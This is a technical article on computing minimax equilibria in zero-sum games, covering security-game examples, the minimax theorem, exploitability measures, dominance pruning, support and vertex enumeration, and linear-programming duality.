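# Computing minimax equilibria in large strategy spaces: enumeration, linear programming and learning dynamics

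## What a minimax equilibrium is and how its computation is measured

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Examples are chess and the contest between a guard force that cannot cover every building and a thief who will pick one of them. A minimax equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies, usually randomized, that gives each side the best result it can guarantee whatever the other does. Every finite game of this kind has at least one. How hard it is to compute an equilibrium depends mostly on how many choices the players have. A computer needs a fraction of a second when each side has a few dozen, but a patrol schedule can have trillions of possible versions, and even listing them takes too long.

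Security agencies use such games. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) lists systems built on a model called the security game, including those for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, US Coast Guard port patrols and the scheduling of federal air marshals. In a security game, a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets, and an attacker picks one target to attack. Some security games are not zero-sum, because the attacker and the defender may value a target differently. Patrols against fare evasion on a metro without turnstiles fit the zero-sum model well, because the transit authority gains the fine an evader pays and loses the fare an evader avoids.

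### A game with three targets

A small security game illustrates the main ideas. An attacker hits one of three targets, A, B and C, worth 6, 4 and 3, and the defender posts one guard at one target. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker gains the target's full worth if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
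|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Attack B** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Attack C** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

This table is the payoff matrix. In general it has m rows, one for each pure strategy of the player who wants a high payoff (here the attacker), and n columns, one for each pure strategy of the player who wants a low one. A pure strategy is one complete choice open to a player. In the example it is one target, but in a game with many moves it is a full plan for what to do in every situation that could arise. John von Neumann introduced strategies in this sense in the 1920s, and *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how he used them. If each player picks a whole plan at the start, a game of many moves becomes a single simultaneous choice, and averaging over dice rolls or card deals removes chance as well. One table can therefore represent chess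 or poker, though it would have an enormous number of rows and columns.

Neither player does well with a pure strategy in the three-target game. Every row contains a zero, so an attacker who commits to one target is guaranteed only 0. A defender who commits to one post does best at A, but then loses 4 if the attacker chooses B. Both can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. Its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. If the defender guards each target with probability 1/3, an attack on A earns 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average, an attack on B earns 8/3 and an attack on C earns 2.

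The attack on A is then the attacker's best response, meaning a pure strategy that does best against the opponent's given mixed strategy. The attacker does not need to randomize, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its parts and so cannot exceed the largest of them (Singh and de Raaij, 2026, *Equilibrium Computation*). To find what a mixed strategy guarantees, it is therefore enough to test it against each of the opponent's pure strategies.

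### The minimax theorem

With pure strategies only, the attacker can guarantee 0 and the defender can hold the loss to 4. Randomization closes this gap completely, in this game and in every other finite two-player zero-sum game. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy"), proved it. Write x for the row player's mixed strategy, y for the column player's, A for the payoff matrix and xᵀAy for the expected payoff. The minimax theorem then reads:

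max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

The number v is the value of the game. On the left side, the row player commits to a mixed strategy first and the column player responds to it; on the right side, the column player commits first. By the theorem, both orders give the same value, so a player loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy beforehand, provided the outcome of the random draw stays secret.

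A player never does worse by moving second, so the left side is at most the right side. To prove the reverse inequality, Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, use the fact that a flat surface separates the origin from any closed convex set that does not contain it. Suppose the two sides of the equation differed, and subtract a number λ strictly between them from every entry of the matrix. In the shifted game, the column player has no mixed strategy that holds every row to zero or less, and the row player has none that earns a positive amount against every column. Now, for each mixed strategy of the column player, plot the payoffs of the m rows against it as a point in m-dimensional space. Add all points that are at least as large in every coordinate. The resulting set K is closed and convex, and it does not contain the origin, because otherwise the column player could hold every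 row to zero or less.

So there is a vector z whose product with every point of K is positive. None of its coordinates can be negative, because K is unbounded above in every coordinate, and a large enough value in that coordinate would make the product negative. Dividing z by the sum of its coordinates gives a probability distribution over the rows, which is a mixed strategy. This strategy has a positive expected payoff against every strategy of the column player, which contradicts the assumption.

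Von Neumann's 1928 proof was very different. He had presented the result in Göttingen in December 1926, and Émile Borel had published on such games in the early 1920s without proving the theorem. Karlin and Peres say the original proof used a fixed-point theorem, which states that certain functions must map some point to itself. Kjeldsen is the better guide because she worked through the 1928 paper itself, and she found neither fixed points nor a system of linear inequalities in it. By her account, von Neumann recognized the theorem's connections to both only gradually, between 1928 and 1944. The connection to linear inequalities turned out to matter most for computation because it allows an equilibrium to be found by linear programming.

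### Solving the example by indifference

A minimax equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating. Karlin and Peres prove that a pair is an equilibrium if and only if, for each player, every pure strategy in the support earns the same payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy and no pure strategy outside the support earns more.

Suppose that all three targets are in both supports. The defender must then guard them so that each attack earns the same amount v. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 minus the chance that A has the guard, so the guard must be at A with probability 1 − v/6, at B with probability 1 − v/4 and at C with probability 1 − v/3. These add up to 1, which gives

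3 − v(1/6 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 1, and hence v = 2 ÷ 3/4 = 8/3.

The defender guards A, B and C with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

The same reasoning gives the attacker's probabilities. On average, guarding a target saves the defender the target's worth times the probability that it is attacked, and the defender is indifferent only if that product is equal for all three targets. The attack probabilities are therefore inversely proportional to 6, 4 and 3, so they are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. The attacker's expected payoff is then 8/3 whichever target the defender guards.

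The attacker hits C, the least valuable target, most often because each player's probabilities come from an equation about the other's payoffs. The guard is usually at A, and the attacks on C stop the defender from always posting it there. Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, found the same pattern in games with any number of attacks and guards, where attack probability times worth is constant across the most valuable targets.

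The algebra worked only because the guess about the supports was right. If C were worth 1, the same equations would give v = 24/17, about 1.41, and a negative probability of guarding C. In the correct solution, C is never attacked or guarded, and the value is 2.4. This holds whenever C is worth less than 2.4, because attacking C then gains less than the value of the game even if C is unguarded. With three targets, one can try the few possible supports by hand, but the number of supports grows very quickly in larger games.

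A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but all of them have the same value, and their strategies are interchangeable. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are equilibria, so is (x₂, y₁). Each player can therefore compute an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that strategies need not be interchangeable in this way in games in general.

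### Exact and approximate solutions

Many algorithms approach an equilibrium without ever reaching it exactly. Exploitability measures how far away they are. It is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the example, if both sides choose each target with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 26/9. The attacker could gain 10/9 by switching to A, which earns 4. The defender could gain 5/9 by always guarding A, which cuts the expected loss to 7/3. The exploitability is therefore 10/9 + 5/9 = 5/3.

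The expected payoff cancels out of this sum, which leaves 4 − 7/3. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) defines its error measure, the gap, the same way, as one player's best-response payoff minus the other's. This form is convenient because computing it takes two best responses and no knowledge of the equilibrium. The two payoffs also bound the value v, since uniform guarding gives an upper bound of 4 and uniform attacking gives a lower bound of 7/3. An algorithm can stop once these bounds are close enough.

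An ε-equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Uniform play is a 10/9-equilibrium, since 10/9 is the larger of the two players' gains. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a pair with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium, and that an ε-equilibrium has exploitability of at most 2ε.

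Conventions vary, so the exploitability that different papers report for the same strategies can differ by a factor of two. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) divides the sum by the number of players, which would give uniform play a score of 5/6. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) keeps the sum but requires it to be at most ε in an ε-equilibrium. Exploitability also scales with the payoffs, which most theory assumes lie between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. Dividing the example's payoffs by 6 lowers the exploitability of uniform play from 5/3 to 5/18 but leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged.

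A small ε limits how much a player can lose, but the strategies may still be far from an equilibrium. For example, if every entry of a matrix lay between 2.66 and 2.67, any pair of strategies would be a 0.01-equilibrium.

An exact solution has exploitability zero, and in the example it consists of a few fractions. Approximate solutions take less time to compute. According to *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, a randomized algorithm can find approximately optimal strategies in less time than it takes to read the whole matrix.

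### Four yardsticks

Methods for computing equilibria differ in what they spend, and four quantities capture most of the difference.

**Work per step.** For many methods, the basic unit of work is the matrix-vector product, which multiplies the payoff matrix by a mixed strategy. In the example, multiplying the matrix by the uniform guarding strategy gives 4, 8/3 and 2, the payoffs of the three attacks. The product takes m × n multiplications for a full matrix. Other methods have steps that take more computation, such as solving a small linear program or searching for a best response among strategies that have not been listed.

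The number of steps an approximate method needs grows as ε shrinks. Multiplicative weights, a classic method, needs a number of matrix-vector products roughly proportional to 1/ε². Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) reduced this to about 1/ε^(2/3) in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, which matches a proven lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01 the two formulas give 10,000 and about 22, but both omit constants and logarithms that can be large. Counting products also leaves out any other work in each step, so a method with fewer steps may not take less time.

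**Memory.** A method may have to store the matrix, a probability for every pure strategy, or only a short list of strategies. Lipton and Young point out in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that writing down an optimal mixed strategy for an exponentially large game can take exponential space, while near-optimal strategies can be short. Fortnow and colleagues show that when the matrix entries are 0 and 1, a near-optimal strategy can choose with equal probability from a list of k pure strategies, repeats allowed, where k ≥ ln(max(m, n)) / (2ε²). For a million rows, a million columns and ε = 0.1, the list needs 691 entries, and squaring the number of rows and columns only doubles its length.

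**Work repeated after a change.** A game can change after it has been solved, for example when a target's worth shifts, a guard falls ill or a new target appears. Suppose C rises in worth from 3 to 5. Two of the nine entries in the matrix change, and so do all six equilibrium probabilities. The defender now guards with probabilities 17/37, 7/37 and 13/37, and the attacker attacks with probabilities 10/37, 15/37 and 12/37. The old solution is a worse starting point here than uniform play, since its exploitability in the new game is 16/9 and that of uniform play is only 1. How much earlier work a method can reuse is therefore a separate question.

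### Polynomial in the matrix, polynomial in the targets

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Whether a zero-sum game can be solved efficiently therefore depends on what the input is. If it is the full payoff matrix, linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in m and n.

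A security game is naturally described by a list of targets with their values and the number of guards. For 100 targets and 10 guards, that is 101 numbers, but the defender can place the guards in about 17 trillion ways, and each placement is a column of the payoff matrix. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix has to work through all those columns, so its running time is exponential in the size of the original description. Xu therefore counts an algorithm for security games as efficient only if it runs in time polynomial in the number of targets, regardless of the number of pure strategies.

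A game with a short description cannot always be solved in time polynomial in the length of that description. Fortnow and colleagues study games in which a small circuit computes any entry of the matrix on request. Computing the exact value of such a game is complete for exponential time, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A fast algorithm therefore needs some further structure in the payoffs. In the security games of Emadi and Bhattacharya, the attacker's payoff is the total worth of the unguarded targets hit, and this structure lets them compute the value in time proportional to the number of targets. When there are more complicated rules about which targets a guard can cover together, whether a fast algorithm exists depends on the rules. Xu proved that for any such set of rules, finding a minimax equilibrium is polynomial in the number of targets exactly when finding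 the defender's best response is.

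## How many pure strategies there are, and what enumeration costs

The most direct way to solve a game is enumeration. A program lists every pure strategy, fills in the payoff matrix and tries pairs of supports until it finds an equilibrium. This works for small games and can find every equilibrium, while faster methods usually find only one. The amount of computation depends on how many pure strategies each player has and how many supports those strategies can form.

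### Counting pure strategies

A defender with k interchangeable guards and n targets has C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) pure strategies, one for each set of k targets the guards can cover. With 40 targets, that is 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 strategies for 3 guards and 847,660,528 for 10 guards. The attacker has 40 pure strategies in both cases, so the payoff matrix for 10 guards has about 34 billion entries and takes up 271 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

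In the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921, both players have many pure strategies. Each player secretly splits B troops over k battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. Each split corresponds to one arrangement of B troops and k − 1 dividers in a row, with the dividers separating the battlefields, so each player has C(B + k − 1, k − 1) pure strategies. For 20 troops and 10 battlefields that is C(29, 9) = 10,015,005, and the payoff matrix has about 10¹⁴ entries.

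The number of pure strategies grows faster still in games with several moves, because a pure strategy fixes a choice at every decision point and the numbers of choices multiply. Suppose a player picks one of three moves, the opponent sees it and picks one of three replies, and the player then picks one of three moves again. This game has only 27 endings. The player has one decision point at the start and nine later ones, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies. Many of these differ only at decision points that the player's own first move rules out, and merging such strategies leaves 3 × 3³ = 81.

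*Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) studies a two-player form of Texas Hold'em in which each player either bets everything or folds. There are 169 strategically distinct starting hands, so each player has 169 yes-or-no decisions and 2¹⁶⁹ pure strategies, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰.

### Dominated strategies

A solver can shorten these lists by dropping strategies that never do better than some alternative. One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more against every pure strategy of the opponent. It weakly dominates the other if it earns at least as much against all of them and more against at least one. Removing a dominated strategy can cause others to become dominated, so in iterated dominance the solver repeats the removal for both players until no dominated strategies remain.

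If C is worth 1 instead of 3 in the three-target game from the previous section, an attack on C earns 1 when the guard is at A or B and 0 when the guard is at C. Neither of the other attacks dominates it alone, because each earns 0 when the guard is at its target. But an attacker who hits A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5 earns 2.4 on average against a guard at A or B and 4.8 against a guard at C, so this mixture strictly dominates the attack on C.

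With that attack gone, the defender has no reason to guard C. Guarding C loses 6 to an attack on A and 4 to an attack on B, while guarding A or B with equal probability loses only 3 and 2 on average. This leaves a game with two attacks and two posts, so the solution in the previous section never uses C.

A linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, can find such mixtures. Write a_kj for the payoff of row k against column j. To test row i, the program chooses a probability p_k for every other row and a margin ε:

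maximize ε subject to Σ p_k a_kj ≥ a_ij + ε for every column j, Σ p_k = 1 and p_k ≥ 0.

Some mixture strictly dominates row i exactly when the largest possible ε is positive. For the attack on C, the largest ε is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. To test for weak dominance, the program fixes ε at 0 and maximizes the mixture's advantage over row i, summed across all columns. If the maximum is positive, the mixture weakly dominates the row.

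The search can also be over the opponent's mixed strategies. Benisch, Davis and Sandholm (2014), in *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets*, use a linear program to look for one against which row i is a best response. In a two-player game, row i is strictly dominated if and only if no such strategy exists. *Computing the Equilibria of Bimatrix Games using Dominance Heuristics* uses a similar program to shrink a game before searching for equilibria.

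Both forms of the test need one linear program per strategy, and each program is nearly as large as the game. Testing row i for strict dominance amounts to subtracting it from every other row and checking whether the resulting zero-sum game has a positive value. A full pass over both players therefore means solving m + n games of almost the original size, whereas a single linear program solves the original zero-sum game. Comparing pure strategies with each other is the only dominance test that takes little enough computation to be worthwhile before solving a zero-sum game.

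According to *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (2009), eliminating strictly dominated strategies leads to the same reduced game in any order and never removes a strategy that an equilibrium uses. The result of eliminating weakly dominated strategies can depend on the order, although in zero-sum games all orders lead to equivalent results. After weak elimination, every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, but some of the original's equilibria may be lost.

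This happens in the three-target game if C is worth exactly 2.4. The mixture of A and B then earns the same as the attack on C when the guard is at A or B, so it dominates that attack only weakly. Yet one of the attacker's equilibrium strategies hits A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Dropping the attack on C is safe when computing a single equilibrium, but it loses equilibria when computing all of them.

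Even a fully pruned list does not show which strategies can form an equilibrium support together. *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (2026) points out that a mixed strategy can be dominated even when every pure strategy in its support is undominated. Suppose three rows earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) against two columns. Each row is a best response to some mixture of the columns, so all three survive pruning. But an equal mixture of the first two rows earns 1.5 against both columns, while the third row earns 2, and every other mixture of the first two rows is dominated as well. Those two rows therefore never form an equilibrium support by themselves, but a solver can detect this only by testing the combination.

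### How much pruning saves

If a defender with 3 guards and 40 targets may also leave guards idle, there are 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 plans. Of these, 821 (under 8%) cover fewer than three targets, and each is weakly dominated by the same plan with another guard added.

None of the remaining 9,880 plans can be eliminated at this stage. For any three targets, suppose the attacker hits only those three, each with positive probability. The plan that covers all three stops every attack, and any other plan lets some through. Every full plan is therefore the only best response to some mixed strategy of the attacker, so no mixture of other plans can dominate it.

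The defender's list shrinks further only after the attacker's does. If 10 of the 40 targets are worth so little that a mixture of other attacks dominates attacking them, the defender can ignore those targets. With 3 guards, this reduces the number of plans from 9,880 to C(30, 3) = 4,060. With 10 guards, the number falls from 847,660,528 to 30,045,015, which is still far too many to enumerate.

Enumeration is even harder for Blotto. In a 2012 experiment, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein asked people to split 120 troops over 6 battlefields, which allows C(125, 5) = 234,531,275 pure strategies. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) studies the equilibria of this game. Both players lose a tied battlefield, so the game is not zero-sum. Equilibria of such games are usually called Nash equilibria, and different ones can have different payoffs.

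No pure strategy in this game weakly dominates another, because every split does worse against itself than any other split does against it. Two identical splits tie on every battlefield, so neither wins any. A different split puts more troops on at least one battlefield and wins it.

Mixtures do dominate some splits. A player can randomize so that each battlefield is equally likely to get any number of troops from 0 to 40, which wins at least 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields on average against any opponent. This mixture dominates the 6 + 15 × 119 = 1,791 splits that send troops to only one or two battlefields, since those win two at most. About one split in 131,000 is of this kind. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski leave open whether splits such as (60, 30, 30, 0, 0, 0) ever appear in an equilibrium.

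They also treat the zero-sum version, in which a tied battlefield counts half for each player. In that version, (115, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) weakly dominates (120, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so checking for dominance by pure strategies can eliminate some splits. But a split appears in some equilibrium exactly when no battlefield receives more than 40 troops, and 63,738,149 splits meet that condition. Any pruning that preserves all equilibria must keep at least these splits, which are 27% of the total.

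Symmetry reduces the number of strategies much more than dominance does here. The six battlefields are worth the same, so a player loses nothing by choosing six numbers and then assigning them to battlefields at random. Ignoring order leaves 436,140 splits, a reduction by a factor of 538. For 20 troops on 10 equal battlefields, 10,015,005 splits become 530. Symmetry gives no reduction if every battlefield or target has a different value.

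Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski then simulated 50 million rounds of fictitious play, a learning method covered in a later section, on a machine with 96 processor cores and 4 terabytes of memory. The learned mixture used 11,008 of the 436,140 splits. The most likely split put 20 troops on every battlefield, which was also the most popular choice in the experiment.

An equilibrium can use far fewer than 11,008 splits. Choosing a number i from 0 to 40 at random and playing (i, 40 − i, i, 40 − i, i, 40 − i) is an equilibrium strategy with only 41 splits in its support, or 21 if order is ignored. Fictitious play uses more because its average keeps every split it has ever played, and it can drift among the game's very large set of equilibria. The 11,008 figure therefore depends more on the learning run than on the game.

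Pruning works far better in the poker game. Removing a dominated strategy there can leave the game tree unchanged, because good strategies may use the same actions. Ganzfried instead defines dominated actions at single decision points and tests for them with linear programs whose size is polynomial in the size of the tree, which avoids listing the 2¹⁶⁹ strategies. His test covers decisions after which the player has no further choices, which includes every decision in this game.

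With stacks of 8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), pruning settles 85 of the first player's 169 hands and 96 of the second's, which leaves 2⁸⁴ and 2⁷³ pure strategies. With 5 big blinds, four rounds of pruning leave 45 and 40 hands undecided. With 3 big blinds, only two hands and one hand remain undecided, so the game fits into a matrix of four rows and two columns.

Pruning can matter more when a game is hard to solve for other reasons. Ganzfried cites a three-player game that an algorithm solved in under 3 seconds after pruning and could not solve in 24 hours without it. But pruning is unlikely to help much in games without such structure. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) shows that, in a random game with m rows and n columns and m ≤ n, the chance that iterated dominance leaves a single outcome shrinks like n raised to a negative power proportional to m.

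### Support enumeration step by step

Once the list is as short as it will get, support enumeration turns the indifference argument of the previous section into an algorithm. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, sets it out for two-player games in general:

1. Choose a size k, then k rows and k columns as the supports.
2. Solve two sets of linear equations. One finds column probabilities that make the chosen rows earn the same amount, and the other finds row probabilities that do the same for the chosen columns.
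3. Reject the pair if a probability is negative or if a strategy outside the support earns more than those inside it. Otherwise the pair is an equilibrium.

The original three-target game, with worths 6, 4 and 3, has 19 pairs to try. Nine have one attack and one guard post. If the two match, the attacker would do better to hit another target, and if they differ, the defender would do better to move the guard, so none of the nine gives an equilibrium.

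Another nine pairs have two attacks and two posts. With A and B on both sides, the equations give guard probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a payoff of 2.4. All probabilities are positive, but an attack on C would earn 3, so the pair fails the last check. The pairs with A and C or B and C on both sides fail in the same way. In the other six, the two supports share only one target, and the defender is indifferent only if the attacker never hits it, so every attack would fall on a target the defender never guards. The last pair, with all three targets on both sides, gives the equilibrium.

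The algorithm skips pairs of supports that differ in size. Making three attacks earn the same amount imposes two equations, and a defender who mixes two posts has only one free probability, which can satisfy both equations only by coincidence. Von Stengel calls a game nondegenerate if such coincidences never occur, meaning that no mixed strategy with k pure strategies in its support has more than k pure best responses. He proves that in these games both supports of an equilibrium have the same size. The version with C worth exactly 2.4 is degenerate, since guarding A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 makes all three attacks equally good.

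If each player has n strategies, there are C(2n, n) − 1 pairs of equal-size, nonempty supports. Choosing k rows and k columns is the same as choosing k rows and the n − k columns to leave out, so each pair corresponds to a choice of n items out of 2n. The subtracted 1 is the pair in which both supports are empty. The documentation for *support_enumeration*, a routine in the economics software library QuantEcon, gives the same formula and advises using the routine only for small games.

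| Strategies per player | Equal-size support pairs | Time at a million pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 184,755 | 0.2 seconds |
| 15 | 155,117,519 | 2.6 minutes |
| 20 | 137,846,528,819 | 38 hours |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 3,750 years |

The program handles one pair of supports at a time, so it needs little memory beyond the matrix itself, but each additional strategy per player nearly quadruples its running time. When Li and colleagues tested the method on random games, it was fast at 10 × 10 and timed out at 100 × 100 and 1,000 × 1,000. For the game with 3 guards and 40 targets, whose matrix is 40 × 9,880, the number of equal-size pairs has 112 digits.

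A good search order can help a lot if one equilibrium is enough. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, try supports of equal size first, starting with the smallest. After choosing the first player's support, they drop every strategy of the second player that does worse than some other pure strategy against every strategy in that support. When the support has only two strategies, two comparisons are enough to rule a strategy out, so many are dropped. A small linear program then tests each remaining pair of supports.

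They compared this with the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, on games with 300 strategies per player and a 30-minute limit. Their method had a lower median time on every class of game in the main comparison, and it solved all the uniformly random games they tried, with up to 1,000 strategies per player. Much of this success came from games that had an equilibrium in pure strategies.

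The same shortcut works worst on zero-sum games. Porter and colleagues varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, and at −0.9, close to the −1 of a zero-sum game, neither algorithm solved any games. As the correlation fell, equilibria became rarer and their supports tended to contain about half of each player's strategies. There are more supports of that size to try than of any other. With 300 strategies, each player has about 10⁸⁹ supports of size 150.

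Enumeration is also impractical at these sizes for finding an approximate equilibrium. Li and colleagues describe a search, due to Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, over lists of equally likely pure strategies like those in the previous section. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and n pure strategies, some pair of lists of length 12 ln(n) / ε², rounded up, is an ε-equilibrium. For 100 strategies and ε = 0.1, that length is 5,527, and there are far more such lists than the 10³⁰ supports.

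### Finding every equilibrium

Enumeration is worth the computation when one equilibrium is not enough. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, note that a zero-sum game has either exactly one equilibrium or infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape, so a finite list of its corners describes them all. With C worth 2.4, the defender has a single equilibrium strategy, while the attacker's equilibrium strategies form the line segment from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

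An analyst who computes only the first of these would conclude that C is safe, and one who computes only the second would expect half the attacks to fall on C. A player who knows the full set can also choose among its strategies. All the attacker's equilibrium strategies guarantee 2.4, but if the defender mistakenly guards C, the first earns 4.8 and the second only 2.4.

Programs that look for all equilibria usually list the corners of two polyhedra rather than supports. The first polyhedron is the region on and above the graph of the attacker's best-response payoff as a function of the defender's mixed strategy. It has a face for each attack, where that attack is a best response, and a face for each post, where the post has probability zero. The second is defined the same way from the attacker's mixed strategies. In a nondegenerate game, an equilibrium is a pair of corners, one from each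 polyhedron, at which every pure strategy of either player is unused or a best response.

This saves work because every corner already satisfies the condition that no outside strategy does better. The method never tests support pairs such as A and B on both sides, which pass the equations and then fail the last check. According to von Stengel, the number of candidates falls from about 4ⁿ support pairs to at most about 2.6ⁿ corners. With 20 strategies per player, that is at most about 200 million corners, compared with 138 billion support pairs.

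*Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games* (Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a program called lrsnash, which lists all the corners for only one player and then searches just the matching faces for the other. Savani maintains an online solver that runs on the same code and accepts matrices up to 15 × 15.

Gambit, a widely used open-source package for game theory, also offers this kind of enumeration. Its *gambit-enummixed* command first removes strictly dominated strategies repeatedly, which cannot lose an equilibrium and almost always speeds up the computation. It then lists the corners of the equilibrium set in exact fractions, which is slow, though users can switch to floating-point numbers. Another option groups the corners into the convex sets that make up all the equilibria. In one documented example, the basic output lists two equilibria, and the grouped output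 shows that every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium.

Maiti and colleagues show how to find all equilibria of an n × n zero-sum game without reading the whole matrix. If at most k strategies per player appear in any equilibrium, their randomized algorithm reads about n × k⁵ entries, up to logarithmic factors, which is far fewer than n² when k is small. The bound does not cover computing time, which still grows combinatorially because the algorithm works with an imaginary matrix that has one row for every possible set of optimal rows and one column for every possible set of optimal columns.

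Finding only one equilibrium of a zero-sum game can avoid most of this work. The height of a point on the defender's polyhedron is an upper bound on the loss from a mixed strategy, whatever the attacker does, and the equilibrium strategies are at the lowest points. Linear programming can find a lowest point without listing every corner or pairing the corners with the attacker's.

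## Linear programming on the full payoff matrix

Linear programming uses the whole payoff matrix at once, so it finds an equilibrium without guessing the supports. It easily solves games with a few thousand strategies per player. With millions of strategies per player, the matrix may not fit on any machine.

### The program and its dual

The attacker's program has a variable x_i for the probability of each row and a variable v for the payoff that the strategy guarantees:

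maximize v subject to Σ x_i a_ij ≥ v for every column j, Σ x_i = 1 and x_i ≥ 0.

One constraint per column is enough, because an opponent who knows the mixed strategy can always respond with a pure one. In the three-target game, the constraints for a guard at A, B and C are:

- 4x_B + 3x_C ≥ v
- 6x_A + 3x_C ≥ v
- 6x_A + 4x_B ≥ v

The equilibrium probabilities from the first section, 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, make all three left sides equal to 8/3. No attacker strategy guarantees more. If we multiply the constraints by 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 and add them, the right side becomes v and the left side becomes 8/3 × (x_A + x_B + x_C), which is 8/3, so v is at most 8/3.

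The three multipliers are the defender's equilibrium probabilities. Any mixed strategy of the defender gives an upper bound on v in the same way, and finding the lowest such bound is a linear program too, called the dual:

minimize w subject to Σ a_ij y_j ≤ w for every row i, Σ y_j = 1 and y_j ≥ 0.

For any pair of strategies, v ≤ w. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the best v equals the best w whenever each program has a solution that meets its constraints. For a game this is always true, since any mixed strategy meets the constraints if v is low enough or w is high enough. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) derives the minimax theorem in this way.

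If the strategies are not yet optimal, w − v is their exploitability. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap is a convex function of the two strategies, so a method that keeps lowering it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not an equilibrium.

### Turning a linear program into a game

In October 1947, George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to John von Neumann. Von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem. Dantzig published a construction in 1951 that turns any linear program into a zero-sum game.

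In Dantzig's game for the linear program "maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0", each player has one pure strategy for each constraint, one for each variable and one extra. The strategy for constraint i earns a_ij against the strategy for variable j and −b_i against the extra strategy. The strategy for variable j earns c_j against the extra strategy. Swapping the two players' choices reverses the sign of the payoff, and all other payoffs are 0.

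For the program "maximize x subject to x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0", this construction gives rock-paper-scissors. The constraint beats the variable, the variable beats the extra strategy, and the extra strategy beats the constraint. The only equilibrium strategy plays each with probability 1/3. Dividing the variable's probability by the extra strategy's gives the optimal solution x = 1, and dividing the constraint's probability by the extra strategy's gives the dual solution. This works for every linear program as long as the extra strategy has positive probability.

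Dantzig pointed out a gap in this construction. For example, suppose the program is to maximize x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. The maximum is 1, but one equilibrium strategy of the game assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two variables and 0 to the extra strategy, so the division is impossible. If both right sides are −1 instead, no values of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the constraints, but the same strategy is still an equilibrium. Finding it is therefore not enough to determine whether the program has a solution.

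Adler's *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* closes the gap in two ways. The first adds a constraint that the variables sum to at most β, where β is large enough not to change whether the program has a solution. The extra strategy then always has positive probability, so solving a single game is enough to determine whether a solution exists. For m equations with whole-number entries no larger than θ, β = m(√m θ)^m + 1 is large enough. With 100 equations and entries up to 10, this β has 203 digits.

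Adler's second method needs no such bound, but it may have to solve as many games as there are variables. It uses each uninformative equilibrium to identify variables for which the condition x ≥ 0 can be dropped. In the example, adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ does not affect the constraints or the objective, so a large enough amount makes any negative values positive. The method then eliminates the freed variables and solves a smaller game.

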